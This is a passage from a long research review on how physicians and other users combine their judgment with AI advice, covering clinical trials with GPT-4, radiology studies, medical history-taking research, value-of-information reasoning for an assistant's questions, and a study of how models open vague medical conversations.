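The medical reference service epocrates cites these scores alongside the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and says that when the model was better than the person, collaboration "made things worse". That is true only in comparison with the model alone, since the physicians with GPT-4 did no worse than those without it.

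The same group then tested decisions about treatment and care instead of diagnosis. In that trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 physicians worked on five cases with or without GPT-4. This time, those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, notes that they still did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

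Physicians using GPT-4 did not fall clearly short of GPT-4 alone either. They scored 41% on this test and GPT-4 alone scored 42%, according to a commentary, Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*. These nearly equal totals can't establish Seampoint's conclusion that the physicians contributed nothing, because the physicians may have corrected some of GPT-4's mistakes and rejected about as much of its good advice. Matching GPT-4 was also no great achievement, since it earned less than half of the available points.

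### When physician and model each give an opinion

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their diagnostic trial, who could use GPT-4 however they liked, lacked skill and experience in prompting a model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring system but specified how physicians and the model would work together.

In the study, 70 US physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. A researcher led every session and showed the participants how to paste the entire case into the chat. In one group, GPT-4 gave its opinion before the physicians answered. In the other, the physicians worked out their own answers with ordinary sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and comment on both.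 The physicians could then keep or change their answers.

| | Free use of GPT-4 (2024 trial, medians) | Prescribed workflow (2025 trial, averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% if GPT-4 went first, 82% if the physician did |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% or 90% |

Physicians scored higher with either workflow than with ordinary sources, by 9.9 points when GPT-4 went first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 points when the physician did (4.0 to 9.6). Neither workflow differed significantly from GPT-4 alone. The paper reports GPT-4's score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, so the teams scored between 2 and 8 points below GPT-4 alone, depending on the workflow and on which figure is right.

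This is the best evidence that a better procedure can remove most of the gap for physicians, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only 30 responses, too few to rule out a real gap of several points. The two trials also had different participants, recruited at different times, and many in the later one already used generative AI often. In the physician-first group, the figure for ordinary sources comes from the same physicians' initial answers, and some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again.

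Given the pattern of changes, a second look is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in that group rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The physicians evidently took useful advice from GPT-4 without taking much that was harmful.

They also did so without much conversation. A third of the physician-first group (14 of 43) typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading the reply. This fits the NOHARM result that the number of messages did not predict the quality of the plan. Unlike the NOHARM physicians, participants in the later trial were shown the two opinions compared side by side and had to decide what to do about the comparison. Everett and colleagues tested these features together, along with pasting in the full case, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

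It is also unclear whether the physician should answer first. Doing so should protect the physician's judgment from the model's influence, but in this trial the physician's answers may have influenced the model. GPT-4 received those answers together with the case and, judging from the transcripts, did not seem to keep its analysis independent, although it was instructed to. A system could avoid this by answering the case before it receives the physician's opinion.

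The difference in total score between the workflows could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a similar finding from the review of 52 clinical studies mentioned earlier, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Comparing studies this way can mislead, because they differ in tasks and systems as well as in the order. But there is no good evidence that making physicians commit to an answer first improves the final result.

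Researchers can see what physicians do with advice if the physicians commit to a diagnosis first. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. Each corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of the diagnoses they had initially got wrong, so more than half of their initial errors remained. Not all of these count as output loss, since the AI must also have been wrong in some of these cases. The physicians also sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis for an incorrect suggestion.

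*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) added a check between the advice and the final decision. Physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the answer of a system called CORA and the documents it cited, and they had to judge whether each document supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own. Their accuracy improved, but inspecting the sources evidently did not stop them from following some wrong answers. They already knew CORA's answer when they judged the documents, which may have made the documents look more convincing than they were.

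### Radiologists and the weight of a second opinion

Radiology is a cleaner test of how experts use a correct second opinion, because the AI reads the image itself and nobody has to describe the case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's prediction. Co-author Pranav Rajpurkar summarised the work at a conference covered in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In his account, the AI outperformed 78% of the 227 radiologists at ranking patients with disease above those without it. But seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

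Probability theory gives a standard for how far an opinion should move someone. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, then

final odds = own odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI gives that reading to patients with the disease than to patients without it. Suppose that a radiologist thinks disease has a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and that the AI's reading is six times as common in patients with the disease. The odds should rise to 1.5, a probability of 60%. A radiologist who gives the AI half the weight it deserves would multiply by the square root of six instead, and end up at 38%. If the hospital orders a further test for any probability above 50%, the AI's correct warning would have no effect.

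Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did underweight the AI in this way, an error they call automation neglect. They also found that radiologists did not allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, an error that can push in the other direction. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account part of what the AI detects, and the full factor of six is too large. Simply telling experts to trust the AI more would therefore correct the first error and make the second worse.

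The AI helped most when its prediction was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and it did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they are uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign a case to a person or to the AI and rarely to both. Dividing work this way is harder with a chatbot. The X-ray system produced a probability for each disease, and the researchers could check how far to trust it, but a language model's advice usually contains nothing so easy to weigh.

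### How much of the case reaches the model

When a physician pastes in the whole written case, any remaining gap is output loss. Everett and colleagues required their participants to do this, but physicians in the NOHARM trial chose what to send. They sent an average of 1.8 messages, which is consistent with pasting the case and asking a follow-up question, but also with asking a brief question about a single drug. Some of the gap in that trial could therefore be input loss, even though the physicians had the complete case.

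A summary by someone who knows medicine can still leave out a lot that a model could use. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a model called RaDaR and tested it by giving it either the full text of hospital records or only a list of symptoms and signs that software had extracted from them.

| Hospital | Full text | Extracted list |
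|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing Hospital | 84.1% | 55.6% |

Each percentage is the share of patients whose disease was among the model's five suggestions. Some of the loss occurred because the extraction software made mistakes that a physician would not make. But the rest came from details that did not fit a standard list, and a physician could also lose those when condensing a long record into a few tidy findings.

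Chen and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which physicians could use RaDaR freely. They enrolled 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 finished. Each physician first diagnosed five patients with rare diseases from memory, then tried again with either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. The two groups started with accuracies of 11.5% and 13.3%. Accuracy rose to 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with search and RaDaR, a difference of 21.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). Both groups spent a little under four minutes on each case.

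This is a much larger gain than in the trials with general cases, probably because the physicians knew so little about these diseases that the model had more to add. A team gap can't be calculated from the trial, because RaDaR's 66.9% at Peking Union, where the trial's 50 cases came from, is for a larger set of patients and was scored differently. RaDaR got credit only if its five suggestions included the exact disease, while the physicians also got credit for closely related diseases.

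Despite this gain, physicians with RaDaR reported high confidence in 65.9% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 27.1% for physicians with only a search engine. A physician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may skip the steps an unsure one would likely take, such as ordering another test or asking a colleague.

In an ordinary appointment, the physician has no finished record to paste because they are still finding out what is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that worked during the consultation. Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of 120 consultations without the assistant and 75% of 140 with it. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). So assistance can help physicians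 even when they have to gather the facts through conversation. But the assistant still depends on what the physician thinks to ask, which makes its position closer to that of the Oxford participants' chatbots than to that of a model with a complete chart.

### Advice on business, money and law

Outside medicine, researchers have rarely compared people who take a model's advice with the model alone. Studies of business, financial and legal advice measure other things.

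The largest study concerns small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs to receive either a standard business guide or an AI business mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The study then tracked their revenues and profits for several months.

On average the mentor made no difference. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well before the study improved by 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper. Those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up 8 to 10% worse off than similar entrepreneurs with only the guide. Both groups asked the mentor for advice, but the researchers read the messages and found that the struggling entrepreneurs tended to ask about harder problems.

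Both kinds of loss could produce this pattern. An owner who doesn't know why customers have stopped coming can't tell the mentor, and will get only general suggestions. GPT-4 might, for example, suggest cutting prices or advertising more, and an experienced owner would be better at seeing which of these would lose money. The trial can't separate these explanations. It also has no score for the model alone, because GPT-4 could not run the shops itself and nobody knows the best decision for each one. The trial adds to the medical evidence a real outcome over months and a clear case in which advice left some people worse off than having no adviser.

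Researchers studying investment advice can at least specify what kind of investor someone is and check whether the advice fits. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, a laboratory study with 64 participants. A language model first asked about each participant's investment preferences and then discussed possible investments. It was often as good as a human adviser at drawing out preferences, but it had trouble when a participant's wishes conflicted, such as wanting both high growth and little risk.

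Those failures made the advice worse. The model's advice tended to steer participants towards suitable investments when it was based on an accurate picture of them, but otherwise it had little effect or led them to unsuitable ones. Pasting in a document can't fix this kind of input loss, because people may not have decided what they want before somebody asks.

Participants also trusted an extroverted version of the adviser more and were more satisfied with it, although it gave worse advice. The study compares advisers only with each other. It does not compare participants' decisions with those the model would have made for the same investors given a complete description, so it does not measure the team gap.

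In law, the most relevant user study covers only how people respond to advice they have already received. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 members of the public, using legal advice written by either lawyers or a language model. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than the lawyers'. In a separate experiment, people did better than chance at telling the two apart, so the preference does not seem to depend on mistaking the model for a lawyer.

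None of these people had to describe a legal problem of their own, and the researchers measured willingness to act, not whether acting would have been right. Still, the study suggests that reluctance to listen to a machine is not the main obstacle for the public in legal matters.

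## How clinicians take a history, and what it contributes to a diagnosis

Medical schools teach doctors to take a history, which means asking patients about their symptoms, the timing of those symptoms and their circumstances, usually before examining them or ordering tests. Doctors don't expect a patient's first description to include everything they need. Researchers have studied these conversations for half a century, and their findings are relevant to input loss because a doctor also has to get the facts from someone who may not know which ones matter.

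### Why a first account is incomplete

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an imaginary patient who types that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. When asked about major illnesses, the patient mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped insulin injection, abdominal pain and odd breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The patient knew these details from the start but had no reason to connect insulin with vomiting.

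The first message also included a possible explanation for the symptoms. Someone who suspects food poisoning will talk about food, and a listener who accepts the idea will ask about food too. Patients and their families also play symptoms down, which can change the advice. In the ChatGPT Health test mentioned earlier, according to the same paper, the recommended level of care in borderline cases was more likely to shift when friends or relatives minimised the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Most of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

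Some patients deliberately withhold information from their doctor. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form*, a study of a form that patients fill in before seeing their GP, quotes a woman with lupus who feared that the pain in her side came from her liver. She hesitated to say so in case she seemed to be telling the doctor what they should know.

According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring about three concerns to a primary care visit on average, but a doctor's typical opening question often elicits only one. That one may not be the most important, since patients often don't mention their main concern first (*Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine*).

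### How much of a diagnosis comes from the history

Medical students often hear that a careful history leads to the diagnosis 80% of the time. *a is for aphorism* traces the saying to a study of one general medical clinic, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). The clinic's physicians recorded the GP's diagnosis from the referral letter, then their own diagnosis after taking the history, and again after examining the patient. They could list up to three possibilities and divided ten points among them to show their confidence. Two months later, the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis in the patient's record.

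In 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one. The physical examination was useful in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven. Further investigation seldom helped when physicians had almost no idea of the cause after taking the history, which happened with eight patients. They found the cause by examination in two of these patients and by tests in one, but never found a definite physical cause in the other five.

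Other researchers got nearly identical results in 1992 and 2000, according to *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine*. In the 2000 study, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations*, the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients.

The figure of 66 out of 80 overstates what conversation contributed. In 37 of the 80 patients, the GP had already reached the final diagnosis, perhaps with the help of an examination, so the clinic's own history added the right diagnosis in only about 29. Hampton and colleagues also excluded 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, because a physical measurement had already provided the diagnosis. If these patients counted as diagnosed by examination, the share diagnosed from the letter and history would fall to 66 of 120, or 55%. Nobody independently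 checked the final diagnoses, so some physicians may have kept to a mistaken first opinion.

How often the history leads to the correct diagnosis also depends on the patients. Hampton and colleagues studied people with fairly non-urgent complaints and warned against applying the result elsewhere, since physical signs may be decisive in an emergency. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites earlier research on 243 patients with chest symptoms, in which the diagnosis was correct after the history in only 41%.

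Physicians in the 1975 study were worse at predicting what should happen to the patient. After taking the history, they correctly predicted for 60 of the 80 patients whether the patient would go back to the GP, stay under the clinic's care with or without treatment, be admitted to hospital or see another specialist.

These studies suggest that, for many outpatients, a doctor can get the decisive facts by asking for them. But they measured what trained physicians could conclude from questions they chose themselves, with the patient in front of them. They don't show that patients volunteer 80% of what a diagnosis requires, or that a model could do as well from text.

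### The opening question and the uninterrupted account

The Calgary-Cambridge guide, which Suzanne Kurtz and Jonathan Silverman published in 1996 for teaching medical communication, sets out a widely used order for the interview. The clinician begins with an open question and lets the patient answer without interrupting. Before pursuing any problem, the clinician asks what else the patient wants to discuss, and they agree on what to cover. Questions about each problem start broad and become narrower. The clinician also asks what the patient thinks is wrong and what they worry about and hope for. From time to time, the clinician summarises the story so that the patient can correct it.

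Recordings show that patients often don't get to finish even their first answer. In 1984 Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel analysed visits to an inner-city practice, mostly with doctors still in training. *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Marvel, Epstein and colleagues, 1999) repeated the analysis with 29 experienced family physicians in the United States and Canada. *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues) later applied similar definitions to visits in primary and specialist care.

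| Recordings | Visits | Patients who finished their opening statement | Time before interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-city practice, 1984 | 74 | 23% | 18 seconds (mean) |
| Family physicians, 1999 | 264 | 28% | 23 seconds (mean) |
| Primary and specialist care, 2018 | 112 | 12% | 11 seconds (median) |

In these studies, interruptions include any remark that steers the patient towards one topic too early, even a polite one such as "tell me more about your pain". The low share in 2018 is not good evidence that doctors have got worse, because the recordings came from trials of tools for making treatment decisions, and many of the visits were about a known illness. In 64% of the visits, the doctor never asked what the patient wanted to discuss.

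Singh Ospina and colleagues also found that patients who were not interrupted took a median of only 6 seconds to state their concerns. Mohammed and Yeung (2019) object that if doctors interrupted after 11 seconds, at least half of the patients should already have stated their concerns. But the two times come from different patients. Patients with little to say finish before the doctor can interrupt, so short statements are bound to be common among the uninterrupted. Neither time measures how long the interrupted patients would have talked.

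An experiment in Israel provides better evidence. For *Length of patient's monologue, rate of completion, and relation to other components* (2004), Rabinowitz, Luzzati and colleagues recorded eight family physicians on an ordinary day. On a second day, they gave each a note asking them not to interrupt until they were satisfied that the patient had finished. Among patients with a new problem, twice as many completed their opening statement on the second day. The median length of the statements rose from 15 to 21 seconds, and the visits did not get longer.

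The evidence that letting patients finish gives doctors better information is weaker. Marvel and colleagues found that patients who finished raised 1.30 concerns on average and those who didn't raised 1.17, a difference that could be due to chance. Singh Ospina and colleagues cite recordings from another clinic, where doctors who let the patient finish correctly identified 85% of the patient's problems after the visit, compared with 82% for those who asked about the patient's concerns but then interrupted and 59% for those who never asked. Not asking seems to have hurt doctors' understanding more than interrupting did, although doctors weren't randomly assigned to these behaviours.

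### Asking what else is wrong

The wording of a question can affect what patients mention. *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) tested two versions of the question that follows the patient's main complaint. In the trial, 224 patients listed their concerns on a survey before seeing one of 20 American family physicians. Each physician saw four patients as usual, then was randomly assigned to ask the rest either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" instead of "anything".

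Among patients who listed more than one concern, 90% said yes when the question used "something" and 53% when it used "anything". Asking with "something" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns compared with the usual visits, while the effect of "anything" could have been chance. In the usual visits, 37% of patients with several concerns left with one unmet. The trial's odds ratio of 0.154 for "something" would reduce that to about 8%. Neither question made visits longer. The proposed explanation is that English speakers use "any" mostly in negative sentences, such as "I don't have any pain", so the word may prompt patients to say no.

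A British trial did not reproduce the effect. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues randomly assigned 21 GPs to ask about "any other concerns", to ask about "some other concerns" or to consult as usual. The wording made no apparent difference to the number of concerns. But only 9 of the 252 patients with complete answers left with a planned concern unspoken, so a better question could have helped very few of them. The trial was also designed mainly to test whether a larger one was feasible. It remains uncertain whether "something" has an advantage outside the original American clinics.

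The timing and subject of the question matter too. *Agenda-setting revisited* (Robinson, Tate and Heritage, 2016) examined 407 ordinary American visits for a new problem. Physicians asked about further concerns or questions in 32% of them, and only three did so immediately after hearing the main complaint. When physicians asked whether the patient had any *questions*, none of the 58 patients brought up a new medical problem. When they asked about *concerns* before the end of the history, 11 of 22 patients raised something, compared with 12 of 51 when they asked later. The physicians chose what to ask and when, so differences between the patients may explain part of the contrast.

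Repeating the question may have limited value. Robinson and colleagues found that none of 25 second or third attempts produced anything new. Marvel and colleagues did find that patients raised more concerns in visits where the physician asked more often, but patients with a lot to discuss may have prompted the extra questions. *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter*, a plan for a review of this research, argues that asking until no topics remain is impractical in a short visit.

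All of these experiments counted separate concerns, such as a sore knee mentioned during a visit about a cough, and not missing facts about a single illness. The student with the severe headache has only one problem, so he might answer "no" to "Is there something else?" without ever saying that the pain came on suddenly. A full list of concerns protects against working on the wrong problem, but finding the decisive detail within a problem takes more specific questions.

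### Focused questions, red flags and the summary

Once the patient has listed their concerns, the clinician asks for the story of each from the beginning, then asks about any missing details. For the headache, an open question such as "How did it start?" lets the student describe the onset in his own words. If he doesn't say how fast it came on, the clinician can ask how long the pain took to reach its worst. Asking closed questions first would limit the conversation to causes the clinician had already thought of.

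Clinicians then ask about red flags even if the patient has given no hint of them. Research on fainting shows why. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 341 patients in which a history of heart disease identified fainting caused by the heart with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%. In other words, 95% of patients with a cardiac cause had such a history, but so did 55% of the others. The likelihood ratios are therefore

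yes: 0.95 / 0.55 = 1.7

no: 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11.

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a cardiac cause before being asked about heart disease. A yes raises the chance to only about 30%, but a no lowers it to less than 3%, so the question is useful mainly for ruling out a cardiac cause. A patient who has heart disease may not mention it because they don't think it's relevant, so a listener who treats silence as a no will underestimate the danger.

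Asking about the patient's ideas and expectations can reveal facts that symptom questions miss. If a GP had asked the woman with lupus what she thought was causing her pain, she could have mentioned her liver without seeming to instruct the doctor. The clinician also learns which explanation the patient has been using to decide what to report. Someone convinced that a sore calf is a pulled muscle may not think to mention a recent long journey, which raises the risk of a blood clot.

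A summary gives the patient a chance to catch what the clinician has misunderstood or reworded. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, a study of how practices carried out a trial for people with several long-term illnesses, found that nurses asked nearly every patient which health problems mattered to them. But the nurses often reworded the answers in more medical terms, even though the printed list of problems was meant to reflect the patient's own view. Reading the list aloud would let the patient object to such changes, but the study doesn't show how many a summary would correct.

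### The cognitive interview

Police face a similar difficulty with witnesses, who may have noticed something important without realising it. In the 1980s the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview to help witnesses remember more. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again, including the surroundings and how they felt. The witness then reports everything, even details that seem trivial or incomplete. Afterwards the witness recounts the events in a different order, often backwards, and tries to recall them from another person's viewpoint. Later versions also tell interviewers to build rapport, ask open questions and avoid interrupting.

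In an experiment that Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues published in 1985, students watched films of violent crimes, and law enforcement professionals interviewed them about two days later. Cognitive interviews produced an average of 41.2 correct details and 7.3 wrong ones, compared with 29.4 and 6.1 for the professionals' usual interviews. That is 40% more correct details, and the share of details that were wrong was slightly lower, at 15% rather than 17%.

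Later research found much the same pattern. In a 1999 meta-analysis of 55 comparisons, Köhnken, Milne, Memon and Bull found that the cognitive interview increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect details by 0.28. Average accuracy was 85%, compared with 82% for other interviews. A 2010 meta-analysis by Memon, Meissner and Fraser also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

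The two memory instructions at the start of the interview suit medical histories best. The student might remember how abruptly his headache came on if he pictured himself in the cinema at the moment it began. The instruction to report everything also helps because patients no longer have to judge what is relevant, which is their main difficulty. Recalling events backwards or through someone else's eyes makes less sense for a sensation that only the patient felt.

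Most of these experiments used films or staged events so that researchers could check each detail. The researchers counted details without assessing whether any of them would change a decision, and one wrong detail about a red flag could do more harm than ten correct but irrelevant ones could offset. A longer account can also mislead the reader. In the Oxford conversations, models sometimes gave too much weight to a minor term the user had mentioned. Clinicians who ask for everything therefore still need to follow up with focused questions and a summary.

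### Which steps work in typed conversation

Most of the interview can be done in writing. A patient can type an uninterrupted account, add further concerns, answer red-flag questions and correct a summary. Patients can also reread what they have written, and nobody has to hurry because others are waiting. But a chatbot that replies to the first message with advice may end the account early.

Writing may help some people disclose what they would not say aloud. In the study of the pre-consultation form, patients found it easier to raise worries such as low mood because the form asked about them explicitly. *Improving Patient-Centered Care for Young People in General Practice* reports that completing an app before seeing their GP also helped young people disclose unmet health needs. One 24-year-old man valued the GP's follow-up questions about his answers, so part of the benefit came from the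 GP. The evidence is mostly what participants said afterwards, and both tools led to a meeting with a doctor who could ask about their answers.

Typed conversation loses the cues clinicians use to decide when to ask more. A doctor can notice that a patient hesitates before saying "fine", winces when sitting down or stops for breath in the middle of a sentence. *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* recommends asking for all concerns early in remote visits, partly because clinicians miss some of these signals. Direct questions can replace a few of them, such as being too breathless to finish a sentence, but patients may not notice their own confusion.

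Physical examination is harder to replace. The patients who benefited most from it in Hampton and colleagues' clinic all had diseases of the heart or circulation. One patient's history suggested heart failure from high blood pressure, but the problem turned out to be a narrowed heart valve. Another appeared to have a clot in a deep leg vein but had inflammation of a surface vein and arthritis of the knee. Patients at home can take their temperature, and some can measure their blood pressure, but they can't listen for a heart murmur. When the choice between a dangerous and a harmless cause depends on a sign like that, more typed questions won't settle it, and the patient needs to be examined in person.

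## How an assistant should choose its questions and when it should stop

When someone types one line about vomiting, an assistant can't conduct a whole clinical interview, so it has to pick a few questions and then give its advice. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, has a rule for this that dates to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 work. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the rule to language models that must decide whether to ask or to act.

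### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer should improve the decision by more than the question costs:

value of a question = L(now) − L(after) − c.

A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, and an expected loss is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. L(now) is the expected loss of the best action given the facts known so far. L(after) is the expected loss once the user has answered. Each possible answer has a best action with its own expected loss, and L(after) is the average of those losses, weighted by how likely each answer is. The last term, c, is the burden of asking, including the demand on the user's time and patience.

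Suppose that a user reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and that 0.2% of people who send such a message have diabetic ketoacidosis. A missed case carries a loss of 1,000 units, and a needless urgent visit carries a loss of 5. Advising home care then has an expected loss of 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, and advising an urgent visit has an expected loss of 0.998 × 5 = 4.99. Home care is therefore the better advice based on the first message alone.

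Now suppose the assistant can ask "Do you take insulin?" and 80% of people with ketoacidosis would say yes. The other 20% might not yet know they have diabetes. Of everyone else, 1% would say yes. Among 10,000 such users, the answers would divide as follows.

| Answer | With ketoacidosis | Without it | Best advice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16 | about 100 | Urgent visit | 100 × 5 = 500 |
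| No | 4 | about 9,880 | Home care | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 |

The total loss of 4,500 is 0.45 per user, down from 2 without the question, so asking is worth about 1.55 per user before subtracting the burden of the question itself. Even after a yes, the chance of ketoacidosis is only about 14%, so most people who follow the advice will make an unnecessary trip. The question is still valuable because an unnecessary trip does much less harm than a missed case.

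### Questions that cannot change the advice

With these costs, an urgent visit is the better advice once the chance of ketoacidosis exceeds about 0.5%. The user's chance starts at 0.2%, so an answer can change the advice only if it is at least 2.5 times as common among people with ketoacidosis as among people without it.

Asking about diarrhoea would fail this test if, say, 30% of people with ketoacidosis had it and 60% of people without ketoacidosis did. A no would raise the chance of ketoacidosis from 0.2% to 0.35%, and a yes would lower it to 0.1%. The assistant would still recommend home care in both cases, so the expected loss would remain 2. The question would therefore have no value, or negative value after counting the effort of asking it.

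A system that tries to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible can waste questions on details that don't affect its advice. It might ask what the user ate to tell two kinds of food poisoning apart, although both call for fluids and rest. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called REVOIR, which instead estimates how much an answer would improve the result. On ambiguous questions and household planning, REVOIR did better with fewer questions than systems that tried to reduce uncertainty. On the household tasks, it also satisfied users' preferences 13 to 15% better than a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking a fifth as many. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often acted without asking. That makes sense for setting a table, but a user with ketoacidosis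 who goes to bed on an assistant's advice may become too ill to correct the mistake.

People may follow a similar principle with each other. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when the best action they can choose now could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information. On this account, uncertainty alone is a weak reason to ask, and it matters most when mistakes would have serious consequences.

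### When to stop

The rule in *Value of Information* is to calculate the value of every candidate question, ask the best one, and repeat with the new facts. The assistant stops when no remaining question is worth the effort of asking.

An assistant can sometimes tell that it should stop asking questions without evaluating any particular one. Even perfect information could only reduce the expected loss to zero, so further questions can't reduce it by more than the amount that remains. If the vomiting user answers no to the question about insulin, the remaining expected loss is 0.4. If each question adds a loss of 0.5, the assistant should give its advice.

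If the user answers yes, the remaining loss is larger, about 4.3, but few questions could reduce it. To bring the chance of ketoacidosis from 14% back below 0.5%, an answer would have to be 32 times as common among people without the condition as among people with it. Hardly anything a user could type about how they feel would be that reassuring, so the assistant should recommend the urgent visit.

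An assistant that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. Suppose that two symptoms are each twice as common in ketoacidosis as otherwise, and that they occur independently. Neither symptom alone reaches the factor of 2.5 that would change the advice, so the rule assigns each question a value of zero. Together, though, the two symptoms give a factor of four, which is enough to change the advice. An assistant that plans several questions ahead would account for this, but its calculation would take much longer.

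A more serious difficulty is that the numbers above are invented, and a real assistant has to estimate them. If only 0.02% of such users had ketoacidosis, the insulin question would be worth 0.11 instead of 1.55. Nobody should expect a language model to estimate accurately how often a particular message comes from someone with a rare emergency, and how much weight to give a missed case is a value judgment. The rule is more useful for testing whether any likely answer to a proposed question would change the advice.

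The assistant may also be able to find the fact without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that can search for missing information themselves, saving a person's attention for questions only that person can answer. A health assistant with access to a medication list could check it for insulin but would still have to ask whether the user had skipped a dose.

### What models do with a vague first message

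Yining Hua and colleagues tested how models open a medical conversation in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published in August 2026. They wrote four cases that begin with a short, misspelled message and become more worrying over the next few messages:

- A 60-year-old man has a stomach ache and nausea, and plans to drink alcohol and go to sleep.
- A 25-year-old has a stabbing pain in the chest when breathing.
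- Someone who suspects food poisoning turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin.
- Someone who may have "pulled" a leg muscle has one swollen calf after a long ride and takes birth control, which together suggest a blood clot.

The researchers sent these messages to three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model went through each case once without any instruction and once with a short one that named no diagnoses. The instruction was to begin with the few questions whose answers would most change how urgent the problem seemed, challenge unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care, and write a summary the user could read to a clinician.

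| What the model did | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected an unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
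| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction changed the order of the conversation in every case except chest pain, where all three models gave warnings and asked questions even without it. Without the instruction, all three answered the message about the sore leg with advice for a strained muscle before asking anything about a clot. Models seem to need such an instruction most when the user's description sounds harmless.

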